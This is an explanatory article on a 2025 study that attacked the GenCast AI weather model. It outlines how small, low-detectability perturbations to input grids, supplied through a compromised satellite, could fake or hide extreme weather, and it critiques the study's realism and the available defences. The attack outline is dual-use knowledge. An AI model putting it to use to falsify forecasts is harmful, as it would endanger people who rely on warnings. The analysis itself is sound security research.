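Few attackers could falsify a weather forecast, but the damage could be severe. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that was then the leading AI system for global forecasts. Its input is a grid of 65,160 points around the world, with values such as temperature, wind and pressure at each. GenCast uses the two latest states of this grid to predict the next one, 12 hours later, and repeats the process to forecast further ahead.

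Weather stations, balloons and satellites rarely measure exactly at the grid points. Weather services therefore combine these observations with a recent forecast to estimate the values there, a step called data assimilation. Satellites supply about 90 per cent of the data, and many countries operate them. The researchers assume that the attacker controls one polar-orbiting satellite, which passes over almost the whole Earth about every 12 hours. They also assume white-box access, which is plausible because many leading weather models are public.

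The attacker adds small errors δ to the two latest states of the grid, Xᵗ and Xᵗ⁻¹, and solves

minimise over δ: A(f(Xᵗ + δᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹ + δᵗ⁻¹))

subject to: for each variable, the errors average zero and their standard deviation is at most ε

Here f is the forecast, and A measures how far the forecast is from what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to invent a storm in London, for example, can set A to the negative of the lowest wind speed forecast in the area. GenCast builds each state from random noise in 40 steps, which is too many to compute a gradient through, so the researchers approximated the process with two steps, one at a high noise level and one at a low level. They refined the errors over 50 rounds.

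About 100 satellites contribute data, so an average one accounts for about 1 per cent of the observation error. Imgrund and colleagues set a stricter limit for the attacker, 0.25 per cent of the normal error in the grid. They tried to produce false forecasts of extreme weather for 100 large cities at random times in 2022 by altering the data from two days earlier. They counted an event as extreme if it was among the top 1 per cent of deviations from normal.

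| Forecast | Noise needed for an extreme event | Average increase at the 0.25% limit | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.1% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 3.0% |
| Rain in 12 hours | less than 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.2% |

In the last column, the defender is assumed to know exactly how much error the data normally contain, but no real weather service knows this. In most cases, the same test would have detected two older attack methods more than 95 per cent of the time, because those methods needed much more noise.

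The attack could also hide real disasters. It removed the heavy rain over the target region from a forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which hit South Asia in 2020, and the storm seemed to weaken plausibly over the sea. It also changed the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina so that it no longer led to New Orleans. The attack hid part of the 2006 European heat wave less convincingly, because the new forecast gave only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer. A meteorologist would probably question that, although an attacker could aim for a more ordinary temperature.

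According to the paper's summary, the attack changes less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements. But in the experiments, this percentage refers to the size of the noise, and the attacker could alter values anywhere on the grid.

A real attacker would still face several obstacles. Imgrund and colleagues note that weather services update their forecasts constantly, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until people act on it. If the model were secret, a black-box attack with 1,000 queries would take 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours.

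The most important gap between this experiment and a real attack is that the researchers altered the finished grid, whereas a satellite operator can alter only raw measurements, which data assimilation then mixes with many others. Turning an altered feature vector back into a working app poses the same difficulty, which Quiring's thesis describes for learning systems in general. To calculate the right errors, the attacker would also have to predict the grid before it is complete. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their strict noise limit makes the scenario realistic, but limiting the amount of noise does not show that one satellite could produce exactly the required pattern.

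Defences have gaps too. A weather service could check every extreme forecast with a traditional physics-based model, but this would miss a storm that an attacker had hidden. A disagreement between the two models would not prove an attack either, because AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier. Training a weather model to resist such attacks would probably take too much computing power.

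Imgrund and colleagues conclude that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data. The experiments show that GenCast is highly sensitive to small, well-chosen errors, which is a good reason to test such models before relying on them. The case for a delay is weaker, because nobody has carried out the attack through data assimilation, and the experiments do not show whether the same false data would affect traditional models less. Developers are also working on AI systems that forecast directly from raw observations. With such a system, an attacker could calculate the necessary changes to each measurement without working backwards from the grid.
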